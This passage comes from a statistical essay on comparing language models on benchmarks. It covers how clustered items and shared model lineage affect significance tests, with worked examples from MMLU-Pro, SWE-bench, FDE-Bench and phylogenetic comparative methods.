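Kotawala measured ICC(D) directly for pairs of the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, and these appear to be the only such values published for language models. With the 14 subjects as clusters, the nine pairs of models adjacent in the ranking had a median ICC(D) of 0.001 and a median design effect of 1.88. That design effect implies that a nominal 5% test has an actual size of 15%.

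The median hides large differences between pairs. The next table shows five pairs. Its last three columns come from applying the normal approximation to Kotawala's figures, and the final column gives the p-value corrected for the design effect.

| Ranks | Gap in points | r | ICC(D) | Design effect | Actual size | p, questions independent | p, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.0004 | 1.4 | 9% | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
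| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 0.46 | 0.036 | 31.5 | 73% | below 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.45 | 0.0067 | 6.7 | 45% | below 0.0001 | 0.12 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.012 | 11.5 | 56% | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.0010 | 1.9 | 15% | 0.007 | 0.05 |

Even an ICC(D) as small as 0.036 means that the lead varies a lot between subjects. The model in fourth place, calme-2.4-rys-78b, leads Reflection-70B by 6.6 points on average. The ICC(D) implies that this lead has a standard deviation of about 9 points across subjects, so Reflection-70B is probably ahead in some of them. The fifth-place model leads the sixth by 1.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. The lead between the top two models, both versions of calme, varies by only about a third of a point.

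In four of the nine pairs, r is 0.90 or more and the design effect is between 1.0 and 1.4. In the other five, r is between 0.45 and 0.75 and the design effect is between 1.9 and 31.5. Models that give nearly the same answers cannot differ much by subject. An estimate of ICC(D) from one pair is therefore a poor guide to its value for another pair on the same benchmark.

Kotawala calls a pair of models "unresolved" if it misses his target of 80% power, which requires a test statistic of at least 2.80, or a p-value of about 0.005 or less. This is stricter than requiring a p-value below 5%. Accounting for clustering raises the number of unresolved pairs from four to six. Ranks 8 and 9 are unresolved even when the questions are treated as independent, although their p-value is 0.007.

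Detecting the gap between the models ranked fourth and fifth would take 433 questions if the questions were independent, but 13,621 with clustering. That is slightly more than the benchmark's 12,032, so the pair becomes unresolved. The difference is still significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.009, or about 0.02 after allowing for there being only 14 subjects. At the 5% level, six of the nine pairs differ significantly when questions are treated as independent. After the correction for clustering, four remain clearly significant, ranks 8 and 9 are borderline, and ranks 5 and 6 are no longer significant.

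Estimates from 14 clusters are imprecise. When Kotawala resampled the subjects, 90% of the ICC(D) values for ranks 4 and 5 lay between 0.021 and 0.044, and the pair was unresolved in only 55% of the resamples. The total number of unresolved pairs was five about as often as six. To check that the method does not create clustering where there is none, he assigned questions to 14 clusters at random, and the ICC(D) fell to about zero.

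These sizes, like the count of unresolved pairs, apply only to claims about academic subjects in general, not about these 14. Subjects are very broad clusters, so Kotawala's figures can't show how strongly paired differences are correlated within a passage or a template. His cluster analysis also excludes four newer models, including GPT-5.5, that he tested on a smaller set of MMLU-Pro questions.

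Another analysis of MMLU-Pro cannot supply the missing estimates. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* compares six models on 1,497 of the benchmark's questions, using a regression with a random effect for each subject and each question. These effects are the same for all six models, so they represent shared difficulty and cancel out of every comparison. The regression gave a standard error of 1.30 points for a gap between two models, almost the same as the 1.28 points from a paired test that ignores subjects. This agreement is not evidence about ICC(D), because the regression would need a separate effect for each combination of model and subject to estimate it.

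### Coding agents

Evaluations of AI agents often run each task several times, and the results of these runs are strongly correlated. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, had a raw ICC of 0.48 between runs of the same task in a pilot study. For agents that fix reported software problems, *Continue or Restart?* (2026) found raw ICCs of 0.71 or more in all four of its data sets. Averaging each task's runs before the test, as Lamberti did, removes the dependence between runs, but tasks from the same software project may still depend on one another.

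*Continue or Restart?* reports enough to estimate that dependence roughly. It compares two agent frameworks, SWE-agent and OpenHands, both running Qwen3.5 on the same 7,102 tasks. SWE-agent solved 47.3% and OpenHands 33.2%, a gap of 14.1 points. Resampling whole software repositories gave a 95% confidence interval for the gap of 12.3 to 16.0 points, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.94 points. If the tasks were independent, the standard error would be at most about 0.47 points, given these solve rates and the correlation of 0.67 between the frameworks' results.

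The true standard error is thus about twice as large, and the design effect is about 4. This estimate treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one. If the ordinary correlation were only 0.5, the design effect would be about 2.7. A design effect of 4 would give an item-level test an actual size of 33%. Any test would still detect a gap of 14 points on so many tasks, but the clustering would matter for gaps of one or two points.

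SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 coding tasks, gives weaker evidence. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (Huang, 2026) compared 134 leaderboard entries and found that 15.9% of all pairs scored within five points of each other. Resampling tasks gave a confidence interval for this share that was 0.0208 wide, and resampling the 12 repositories the tasks came from gave one that was 0.0238 wide. Squaring the ratio of these widths gives a design effect of about 1.3. But the share summarizes 8,911 pairs, so it can't show how strong the clustering is for any one pair.

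Twelve repositories are also too few for a reliable estimate, especially because their sizes differ so much. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) notes that one of them contributes 46% of the tasks and therefore uses resampling by repository only as a check on its main results. The uneven sizes make even a weak correlation important. The m in the design effect is at least 119, although the average repository has only 42 tasks. An ICC(D) of 0.01 would give a design effect of 2.2 and an actual test size of 18%.

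### Templates

Templates can produce many more items per cluster than passages do. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) tests whether language models share human illusions about time, using 6,684 scenarios generated from 115 templates, or about 58 per template. It calculates standard errors by template, and its comparison of models with people includes a separate effect for each combination of model and template. The regression on MMLU-Pro lacked this kind of effect. The variance of the model-template effects and the residual variance would be enough to estimate an ICC(D) for two models.

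Such estimates would be easy to publish, because they require only the scores that every comparison already uses. Without them, the plausible range for ICC(D) on this benchmark is wide. If ICC(D) were 0.1, as in the comparison of the top two models on *DiagnosticIQ*, the design effect would be 6.7 and a nominal 5% item-level test would have an actual size of 45%. If it were 0.01, the design effect would be 1.6 and the actual size 12%.

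## What changes when the models share lineage?

Models, like items, can be related. Developers often build a new model by training an older one further (fine-tuning) or by training the new one on a teacher model's answers (distillation), and models related in these ways tend to get the same questions wrong. This can invalidate a test that correlates two properties across 20 or 40 models, because the test shuffles the models themselves. Related models are not independent, just as neighbouring sites in a Mantel test are not. Shared lineage does not invalidate a test that compares two models by flipping the signs of their score differences on items.

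### Comparing two relatives item by item

The sign-flip test does not assume that model A's scores are independent of model B's. Suppose A leads B by two points on 1,000 independent questions. If the models are unrelated, they might disagree on 400 questions, with A winning 210 of them, which gives a p-value of 0.34. If B is a fine-tuned version of A, they might disagree on only 60, with A winning 40, which gives a p-value of 0.013. Both p-values are correct. Agreement between the models reduces the variance of the paired differences, and the distribution produced by flipping their signs narrows to match, so the test gains power without producing more false positives.

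Kotawala's most similar pairs of models on MMLU-Pro had small design effects from item clustering, but the effects may not be small for every pair of related models. For example, fine-tuning a model on chemistry may change its answers to a few groups of chemistry questions and almost nothing else. The two versions then agree on most of the benchmark, and their few disagreements fall in a handful of clusters.

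Whether two models share a developer is a poor predictor of how closely they agree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly the errors of nine models correlate on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.437 between two OpenAI models, 0.435 between two Meta models, and 0.389 on average between models from different families. At equal error rates, the variance of the paired differences would be only about 8% lower for the OpenAI and Meta pairs than for the average pair from different families. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Related models can also be far more alike than the OpenAI and Meta pairs, as the two versions of calme were on MMLU-Pro.

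An item-level test treats the two models as fixed. If a developer fine-tunes one base model with a new method and the result beats the original, a small p-value is evidence that the method helped that base model. To support the claim that the method helps base models in general, the developer needs to test it on several, and the number of independent lineages then matters more than the number of questions.

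### Species as data points

Biologists faced the same problem when they correlated traits across species. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985), Felsenstein imagines a study of brain and body size in eight species. An ordinary regression on eight independent points has six degrees of freedom. If the species are four pairs of close relatives, the study has only about four independent points, and the degrees of freedom are closer to two.

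Felsenstein's worst case has 40 species in two groups of 20. The two traits evolve independently, but the groups diverged long ago and differ in both. Regressing one trait on the other gives a significant slope (p < 0.05), although neither group shows a significant relationship on its own. He calculates that the 40 species are worth about three independent points. A rank correlation is hardly any better (p < 0.065), because it also assumes independence. Random sampling doesn't help either. If two ancestors each leave 100 nearly identical descendants, a random sample of 50 descendants still contains only two independent points.

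The effective sample size for spatial correlations, discussed earlier, can also be used to estimate the effect of shared lineage. Suppose 20 models come from four families of five, and two unrelated properties each have an ICC of 0.8 within families. The 20 models are then equivalent to about 5.7 independent ones, and a permutation test that shuffles all the models without regard to family rejects roughly 40% of the time at the nominal 5% level. If only one of the properties is correlated within families, the test keeps its nominal size, as the Mantel test does when only one variable is autocorrelated.

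Harmon and Glor (2010), in *Poor Statistical Performance of the Mantel Test in Phylogenetic Comparative Analyses*, measured the error of Mantel tests by simulating two unrelated traits on evolutionary trees of 5 to 50 species, with 1,000 data sets for each tree size. The partial Mantel test, with the evolutionary distances between species as its third matrix, found a significant correlation about 20% of the time at the nominal 5% level. Controlling for ancestry this way fails for the same reason as controlling for geographic distance.

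A modified test, in which close relatives are more likely to swap places than distant ones, had an error rate of about 5% in simulations, but the analyst in those simulations knew the true tree. Both Mantel tests missed many more real correlations than a method that uses the trait values directly, so Harmon and Glor recommend Mantel tests only for data that exist solely as distances between pairs.

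### A correlation across 21 language models

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, ran both a free and a restricted permutation test on language models. They had 21 models: five each from the BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and XGLM families, and SmolLM3 on its own. For each model, they calculated four measures of how far it represents different languages in the same way:

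- ILO counts how often the nearest neighbours of a word fragment, in the model's internal representation, belong to other languages.
- ANC is the average correlation between a neuron's activity on the same sentences in two languages.
- λ is the share of word fragments that fit a statistical description of another language better than that of their own.
- CKA compares the overall geometry of the representations.

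They then fine-tuned each model on English data, tested it on other languages, and correlated the models' average scores, called transfer scores, with each measure. The free test shuffled the transfer scores among all 21 models, while the restricted test shuffled them only within families. The last column gives the correlations within BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and XGLM, in that order.

| Measure | Rank correlation | p, free | p, within families | Correlation in each family |
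|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, −0.1 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.0001 | 0.405 | 0.9, 1.0, 0.7, −0.7 |
| λ | 0.52 | 0.018 | 0.056 | 0.6, −0.9, 0.7, 0.3 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.558 | 0.931 | 0.0, −0.4, −0.5, −0.1 |

The paper describes its p-values as one-tailed, but those from free permutation must be two-tailed, because a positive correlation would not give a one-tailed p-value of 0.558.

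The free p-values of 0.0001 are almost certainly too small. Holmström and colleagues estimate that the effective number of independent units between families is about five. Their main results list at least one model from each family. If BLOOM-7.1B, OPT-6.7B, Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B and XGLM-4.5B represent the five families, transfer has a rank correlation of 0.8 with both ILO and ANC. Eight of the 120 possible orderings of five models give a correlation at least that high, so the one-sided p-value is 0.067. Even perfect agreement among five families would give 1/120, or 0.008, so a p-value of 0.0001 is possible only if models from the same family count as separate evidence.

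The association with ANC could still be real. The within-family shuffle leaves each family with the same set of transfer scores, so it preserves every difference between family averages. Its null hypothesis is that transfer is unrelated to the measure among models of the same family. Suppose training on more languages gives a developer's models more shared representations and better transfer, to the same extent at every size. The association would then exist between families but not within them.

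The restricted test also has less power, because it uses only the differences within four small families. ANC's correlation with transfer is strongly positive in three families and −0.7 in the fourth, and a random ordering of five models gives −0.7 or less 12% of the time. The test's statistic was the rank correlation across all 21 models, which differences between families dominate. A test based on the average of the four within-family correlations would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.03 for ANC and 0.26 for λ. Nobody chose that statistic in advance, so this result is not strong evidence for ANC, but it shows that the p-value of 0.405 is very weak evidence against ANC.

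ILO has the best support because it passes both tests. But the within-family shuffle assumes that models in the same family are exchangeable, and they differ in size. BLOOM, for example, ranges from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Holmström and colleagues note that larger models in most families have both more sharing and better transfer, which alone could produce a small within-family p-value. Their control for size leaves a correlation of 0.84, but they apply it across all 21 models and not in the within-family test. The within-family test therefore rules out differences between families as the explanation for ILO's result, but not size.

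### Tests on pairs of models

Other studies correlate two properties of pairs of models, so their data have the form that a Mantel test uses. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied all 703 pairs of 38 models. Each model answered 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. They measured how well two models' answers compress together in a file compressor, then removed the part predicted by the answers' length and mix of characters. The resulting score is higher when two models generate text more differently, because answers that share less structure compress less well together.

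Tieman and Markou compared this score with how often the two models chose the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks. Pairs with a higher score tended to share fewer wrong answers, with an average partial rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and for how similar the answers were in meaning.

The 703 pairs are far from independent, because each model appears in 37 of them. The paper writes a value for models i and j as x_ij = μ + g_i + g_j + e_ij, where g_i is the effect of model i on all its pairs and e_ij is specific to the pair. If all these effects are independent, the average over all pairs of M models has variance

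Var(x̄) = 4σ_g²/M + σ_e²/[M(M − 1)/2].

The first term shrinks only as the number of models grows. In this study, the effects of individual models account for 58.6% of the variance in the diversity score's ranks. At that share, the 703 pairs provide about as much information about the average score as 32 independent pairs would.

Pairs that share a model are not independent, so Tieman and Markou use a bootstrap that resamples models instead of pairs. Each of its 2,000 rounds draws 38 models with replacement, forms all pairs of different models among them, and recalculates the partial correlation. In 300 simulations with no true association, the nominal 95% interval excluded zero 3.0% of the time, which is good evidence that the bootstrap handles the dependence.

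However, it does not account for families, because it draws each model separately, as if the effects g_i were independent. If the models come in families of m whose effects have correlation ρ_g, the first term of the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ_g. The 38 models came from 20 providers, and at least two pairs of them are a single model run under two settings. If the models formed 19 families of two with ρ_g = 0.5, the true standard error of the average would be about 22% larger than the formula gives, and families of uneven size would make it larger still. A bootstrap that drew whole families would account for this dependence, but it would be less reliable with 20 or fewer units.

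The published 95% interval for the average correlation, −0.309 to −0.122, omits the uncertainty from sampling individual models, let alone families of models. It is based on the spread of the estimates across the ten benchmarks, so it describes how the average might vary if the same 38 models took other benchmarks. All ten comparisons use the same diversity scores, so an unrepresentative set of models could push all ten estimates in the same direction. The bootstrap intervals for single benchmarks extend about 0.21 to either side on average, and only four of the ten exclude zero. In the worst case, where the errors from sampling models are identical on every benchmark, the interval for the average would run from about −0.43 to −0.01, without accounting for families.

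Shared ancestry can also create a correlation between two measures computed on pairs of models, and resampling does not remove it. Even if models inherit their writing style and their typical mistakes separately, pairs of relatives will be close in both, so the two measures will correlate across pairs. This matters for the claim that models fail alike because they generate text alike, but not for simply picking models that fail on different questions.

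PhyloLM infers the descent of models from their outputs, so it can be used to hold lineage fixed. It treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's continuation as the variant of that gene, then calculates a genetic distance between models. Tieman and Markou applied it to the 30 of their models that were still available. With PhyloLM distance held fixed, the correlation between the diversity score and shared wrong answers was −0.112, with an interval that just included zero (−0.232 to 0.008). For a version of the score that removes the effects of single models, the correlation was −0.270 (−0.402 to −0.138).

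The second result suggests that the association goes beyond lineage, but PhyloLM may have measured lineage badly here. It works best on models that only continue a text, whereas these models answered through chat interfaces, where the first four characters are mostly the opening of a reply. PhyloLM distances from two sets of prompts had a rank correlation of only 0.60. Even a perfect measure would not remove all family structure, as the partial Mantel test shows. Excluding all pairs with a known common ancestor would be a more direct check.

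### Related models as judges

Many benchmarks use language models to grade answers, sometimes in panels. Kohli asked how many independent votes such a panel provides. The nine models in his study came from seven families, and he counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

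The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the questions and its best single member on 71.8%.

Lineage explains little of this result, since errors were nearly as correlated between families as within them. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Seven judges with the full panel's average correlation would have provided 2.09, so the smaller panel size accounts for part of the drop. The rest occurred because the best judges' errors were more correlated, at about 0.44. The full panel had only two pairs of related judges, so the comparison between related and unrelated judges is imprecise.

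Some errors coincide because a question is hard for every model. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions on which people disagreed to a similar degree, and the average correlation fell to 0.06. He concludes that difficulty explains little. But questions that divide people are not always hard for models, so his test probably understates the role of difficulty. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang et al., 2026) instead estimates difficulty from the models themselves. For each pair among 18 models, it uses the failure rate of the other 16 on each question to predict how often the two should fail together. It still finds significantly more joint failures than predicted.

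Kuai and colleagues also found that judges tended to approve too many answers from models whose failures resembled their own, with a correlation of about 0.51 on MMLU-Pro questions and 0.44 on mathematics problems. This can bias a comparison of two models. If a judge has this tendency and is related to model A, it raises A's scores on many items and shifts the paired differences in A's favour. A sign-flip test will then correctly detect that A's scores are higher, but the difference may be due to the judge. A larger benchmark would only make the misleading result more statistically significant.

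Having several judges is easier to deal with, because an analyst can average their verdicts into one score per item before flipping signs, as Lamberti averaged repeated runs.

### Remedies and their assumptions

When testing a correlation across models, the simplest remedy for shared lineage is to average the models in each family and treat the averages as the data. A permutation test on the averages is valid if the families are independent of one another and exchangeable. This test ignores all evidence within families, and with five families its one-sided p-value can't fall below 0.008.

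Family labels may also hide deeper relationships. Biologists who used the genus as their unit had the same problem, because taxonomic ranks are uneven. Felsenstein notes that the fruit fly genus *Drosophila* may be as old as the order of primates. Model names can be just as misleading. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the models in the study by Tieman and Markou, belongs to two families because it has Llama's weights and learned from DeepSeek's answers.

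A regression with random effects for families keeps all the models:

y_if = α + βx_if + u_f + ε_if,

where y_if and x_if are the two properties of model i in family f, and u_f is a shift common to the family. It assumes that the shifts are independent draws from one distribution, usually a normal one, and that they are unrelated to x. The second assumption would fail if, for example, a developer's training data raised both properties at once. The estimate of β would then mix the relationship within families with the effect of the data. Separate fixed effects for each family avoid this assumption but use only the differences within families, so they have the same low power as the within-family permutation test. With five families, the variance of the random effects is also hard to estimate.

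Phylogenetic regression uses the whole family tree. Felsenstein proposed a version called independent contrasts, which starts with two species that have a common parent. The difference between them in a trait depends only on what happened after they split, so it is independent of the difference between any other such pair. The analyst records this difference, replaces the two species with a weighted average of their trait values to represent their parent, and repeats the procedure toward the root of the tree. A tree of n species gives n − 1 contrasts. After dividing each by its standard deviation, the analyst tests whether the contrasts in one trait correlate with those in another.

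This method requires the correct tree, the length of every branch, and a model of change. The usual model is Brownian motion, in which a trait drifts at random and the variance of the change is proportional to time. *The effects of topological inaccuracy in evolutionary trees* (Symonds, 2002) found in simulations that mistakes in the tree make wrong conclusions more likely, and that mistakes near the tips do more damage than those near the root.

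For language models, the order of descent is often public, but Brownian motion is a doubtful assumption. Holmström and colleagues found that λ rose from 0.13 to 0.79 between two early checkpoints of one BLOOM model. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised λ from 0.21 to 0.84 in the smallest BLOOM model but by no more than 0.07 in the larger ones. Neither training time nor the amount of data would give sensible branch lengths for changes like these. Distillation and merging can also give a model two parents, which a tree cannot represent.

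An analyst can avoid needing branch lengths by using only pairs of sister models, such as two fine-tuned versions of the same base model, with one pair from each lineage. For each pair, the analyst multiplies the difference in one property by the difference in the other, then applies the sign-flip test to the products. The test assumes that the lineages are independent and that, under the null hypothesis, a product of any given size is equally likely to be positive or negative. The second assumption can fail if one sister is larger or had more training, since either may raise both properties. With five lineages, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.063, so the test needs at least six lineages to reach significance at the 5% level.

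## Which tests keep their stated error rate when clusters are known?

Several tests can account for clustering when an evaluator knows which items share a passage, template or repository. They all treat the cluster as the independent unit, but differ in how many clusters they need and what else they assume.

All of these tests can be illustrated with a benchmark of ten passages with ten questions each. For each passage, the evaluator counts the questions that only model A answers correctly and subtracts the number that only model B answers correctly. The ten results are 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3. They sum to 20, so A leads by 20 percentage points. The models disagree on 50 of the 100 questions, and A is right on 35 of those. A test that randomly swaps the two models' results on each question independently gives a p-value of 0.007.

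### Flipping whole clusters

The simplest fix is to give all the differences in a cluster the same random sign. The evaluator adds up the differences in each cluster, flips the signs of these totals, and compares the observed sum with the flipped sums. Ten passages have 1,024 possible sign patterns, and 100 of them give a sum of at least 20 in either direction, so the p-value is 0.098 and A's lead is no longer significant.

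The test is exact if the clusters are independent and reversing the signs of all the differences in a cluster together leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The differences within a cluster can depend on one another in any way.

Under the average null, this symmetry is an extra assumption, and skewed leads can cause false positives, as they can with single items. Adding passages helps, but adding questions to each passage doesn't.

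### Few clusters with many items each

Economists often have data from only a handful of villages or schools, as Ritzwoller and colleagues note. Canay, Romano and Shaikh (2017), in *Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption*, developed a theory for such cases. Applied to a benchmark, their test has four steps:

1. Calculate A's mean lead in each of the C clusters separately.
2. Divide the average of these leads by its standard error, s/√C, where s is their standard deviation.
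3. Flip the signs of the leads in all 2^C ways and recalculate the ratio each time.
4. Take as the p-value the share of patterns whose ratio is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

The leads need only be approximately symmetric. If a cluster contains many weakly dependent items, its mean lead is close to normally distributed. Canay and colleagues prove that the test's size approaches the nominal level as the clusters grow, even if the number of clusters stays fixed. The clusters can have different variances, and they can depend slightly on one another as long as their estimated leads become independent in the limit.

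However, the proof requires the lead in every cluster to centre on the same value, which is zero under the null hypothesis. If A is truly better on some templates and worse on others, adding items brings each template's estimated lead closer to its own true value rather than to zero. The theorem then no longer applies, and the test again relies on the templates' true leads being symmetric around zero. This is the situation in which item-level flips fail on benchmarks, so the theory is of limited help here.

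Canay and colleagues also compared sign flips with an ordinary t-test on the cluster estimates, which has C − 1 degrees of freedom. They simulated sets of 8 and 16 normally distributed estimates, with a standard deviation of 1 in half the clusters and between 0.1 and 5 in the other half. Over 100,000 repetitions, a version of the sign-flip test that breaks ties at random to reach exactly 5% rejected a true null hypothesis 5% of the time in every condition. The usual version is slightly stricter and rejects a true null hypothesis 4.7% of the time (12/256) with eight clusters.

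The t-test's error rate never exceeded 5% but could fall well below it when the standard deviations differed. When the standard deviations were equal, the t-test was slightly more powerful than sign flips. In the example with ten passages, the t-test gives p = 0.077, close to the 0.098 from flipping whole passages.

### Two applications

*FDE-Bench* flips whole clusters in practice. In each of its 136 tasks, an AI agent must turn application code into a running service. The tasks belong to 14 scenario families of 3 to 18 tasks each, and tasks in a family share parts of their structure. The statistic is the mean difference over all tasks, so large families count for more than they would in the test by Canay and colleagues.

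Fourteen families have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 sign patterns, few enough for a computer to list. Gemini-3.6-Flash solved 102 tasks and its smaller relative Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite solved 72. A gap of 30 or more tasks appears in 24 of the patterns, so p = 0.0015. This is below 0.0024, the Bonferroni threshold for comparing all 21 pairs of the benchmark's seven models. Claude-Sonnet-5 solved 99 tasks, three fewer than Gemini-3.6-Flash. For that pair, 9,728 patterns give a gap of three or more tasks, so p = 0.59.

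*FDE-Bench* reports no item-level p-values for these pairs, but its other results put bounds on them. All seven models failed the same ten tasks, so Flash-Lite can have solved at most 24 of the 34 tasks that Gemini-3.6-Flash failed. The item-level p-value for that pair is therefore at most about 0.001. For Claude-Sonnet-5, the same reasoning gives a value between 0.25 and 0.78. Neither conclusion depends on the choice of unit.

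It is also uncertain whether the families are a sample from a larger set. They are categories such as writing container files from source code or setting up alerts. New tasks will come from the same collection of blueprints, so a second edition would probably cover the same 14 families. The family-level p-values suit a claim about deployment work in general but are probably too conservative for a claim about these 14 kinds of work.

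Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, tested an agent with and without one of its components on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. An agent that misses a rule can get stuck and lose all the later levels, so levels of the same game are far from independent. Courtis and colleagues reduced each game to a single difference in levels completed, then flipped the signs of these per-game differences.

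The paper lists nine games in which the two versions completed different numbers of levels. The full version was ahead in all nine, by 33 levels in total. Swapping the version labels for whole games gives p = 2/2⁹, or about 0.004. Swapping them for each level separately would give 2/2³³, or about two in ten billion. The component probably helps, but the evidence should be counted as nine games rather than 33 levels.

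### The clustered standard error

Miller's clustered standard error needs no permutations. If R_c is the sum of the deviations from the overall mean d̄ in cluster c, the formula given earlier is

SE = (1/n) √(Σ_c R_c²).

In the example, each R_c is the passage's total minus 2. Their squares add up to 90, so the standard error is √90/100, or 9.5 points. A formula that ignores the passages gives 6.8 points. The 95% confidence interval is the lead plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 1.4 to 38.6 points, and the p-value is 0.035.

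With many clusters, this method is valid under the average null even if the leads are skewed. With few clusters, it rejects too often, which explains why it finds a significant lead here when whole-cluster flips do not. The formula measures deviations from d̄, which the evaluator calculated from the same clusters, so the deviations are slightly too small. Using the factor 1.96 also assumes that the standard error is known, although ten passages give only a rough estimate of it.

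For equal clusters with normally distributed totals, the size of a nominal 5% test follows from the t-distribution:

| Clusters | Actual size |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 50 | 6% |

Multiplying the standard error by √(C/(C − 1)) and using a t-distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom removes the error in this case. In the example, the standard error becomes 10.0 points and p rises to 0.077, the same as for the t-test on passage means.

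The correction makes almost no difference for the 588 passages of DROP or the 250 problems of MGSM. It matters for the 12 repositories of SWE-bench Verified. Without it, the test's false positive rate would be about 9% even if the repositories were equally large. One repository contributes nearly half the tasks, which makes the normal approximation even less reliable, so the correction may not be enough.

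### Resampling whole clusters

A cluster bootstrap estimates uncertainty in the gap by simulating new versions of the benchmark. The evaluator draws C clusters at random with replacement, keeps all the items and both models' scores in each, and recalculates the gap. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form a confidence interval.

The bootstrap is mainly useful for statistics with no simple standard error, such as an F-score or an Elo rating. For a difference in means with clusters of equal size, it adds little, because its standard deviation equals Miller's clustered standard error, apart from simulation noise. It therefore has the same weakness when there are few clusters. In the example, it gives an interval of about 1 to 38 points, and drawing more resamples would not fix the weakness, because they all come from the same ten passages.

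*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 language models by the speed, memory use and energy use of the code they wrote in seven programming languages. Whenever two models both solved a problem in the same language, the better solution won a "duel". A Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength that predicts its chance of winning, turned the duels into a ranking. To compare pairs of models, Rua and colleagues refitted the ranking on each of 10,000 resamples. They resampled whole problems rather than single solutions because results for the same problem are correlated across languages.

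One of their two sets has 99 problems and the other has 10. They warn that the smaller set leaves the tests "little power", but the tests may also produce too many false positives. With 78 pairs of models, their correction for multiple testing requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/78, or 0.00064. If the ten problems behave like ten equal clusters with normally distributed effects, a bootstrap p-value of 0.00064 corresponds to a true p-value of about 0.01. The correction depends on the far tails of the distribution, where the bootstrap approximation is least reliable with ten clusters.

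### Mixed models

A mixed model is a regression in which some effects are fixed quantities to estimate and others are random draws from a distribution. Mandujano Reyes, in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, proposes one for benchmarks with clustered questions. Model k's score on question i of cluster c is

s_ick = μ + α_k + u_c + v_ic + e_ick.

Here μ is the overall average, α_k is the fixed effect of the model, u_c is a random effect of the cluster, v_ic is a random effect of the question and e_ick is the remaining noise. As noted earlier, effects that all models share cancel out of a comparison. Subtracting B's score from A's leaves

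d_ic = (α_A − α_B) + (e_icA − e_icB).

The noise terms are independent across questions, so the paired differences in this model are independent, even within a cluster. The mean of the n differences has variance 2σ_e²/n, where σ_e² is the variance of the noise.

The published results match this formula. In the comparison of six models on MMLU-Pro, the estimated noise variance was 0.1265. The formula gives a standard error of √(2 × 0.1265/1,497), or 0.0130, the value Mandujano Reyes reports for every pair. Paired tests that ignore the subjects gave standard errors between 0.0113 and 0.0140. The lowest was for two closely related models, Yi-6B and Yi-6B-Chat. The mixed model uses the same noise variance for all pairs, so its standard errors don't reflect the extra precision of comparing closely related models.

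Mandujano Reyes first fitted the model without the question effect, which raised the standard error to 0.0157. Without that effect, the shared difficulty of each question counts as noise, so the comparison loses most of the benefit of pairing. Restoring the question effect was correct, but it does not address clustering. The full model reproduces the paired formula without clusters, although Mandujano Reyes writes that it includes Miller's clustered formula for two models as a special case.

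To capture clustered differences, the model needs an effect w_ck for each combination of model and cluster. The difference then becomes

d_ic = (α_A − α_B) + (w_cA − w_cB) + (e_icA − e_icB).

The new term is the same for every question in the cluster. If all the w_ck are independent with variance σ_w², the variance of the mean difference is

2σ_w² Σ_c m_c²/n² + 2σ_e²/n,

where m_c is the number of questions in cluster c. The ICC(D) is σ_w²/(σ_w² + σ_e²), so this is the design-effect formula in another form.

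The missing term could change the results of the six-model comparison. Three of its 15 gaps are significant in paired tests after a Bonferroni correction. Subjects average about 107 questions each, so an ICC(D) of 0.01 would give a design effect of at least 2.1. The largest gap, 5.3 points, would then have a p-value of about 0.004, just above the corrected threshold of 0.0033, and no gap would be significant.

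This applies only to claims about academic subjects in general, not about these 14. But Mandujano Reyes recommends the same statistical model for questions about reading passages and for translated items. The clusters in those benchmarks are usually a sample, and the model's standard errors would ignore the clustering of the differences.

Even with the extra term, a mixed model assumes that the effects are roughly normal, and the simple version also assumes that σ_w² is the same for all pairs of models. The second assumption is probably often wrong, because Kotawala's ICC(D) values for MMLU-Pro differ so much between pairs. For two models, an evaluator can avoid it by fitting a single random cluster effect to their differences.

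Software can also hide the uncertainty. In an early simulation by Mandujano Reyes, a fit to weakly clustered right-or-wrong scores estimated both variance components as zero and became an ordinary regression without warning. For the MMLU-Pro data, his software switched to the normal distribution because there were more than 3,000 scores. In a model with the extra term, the choice of distribution would depend on the number of subjects instead. There are 14, which calls for a t-distribution with about 13 degrees of freedom.

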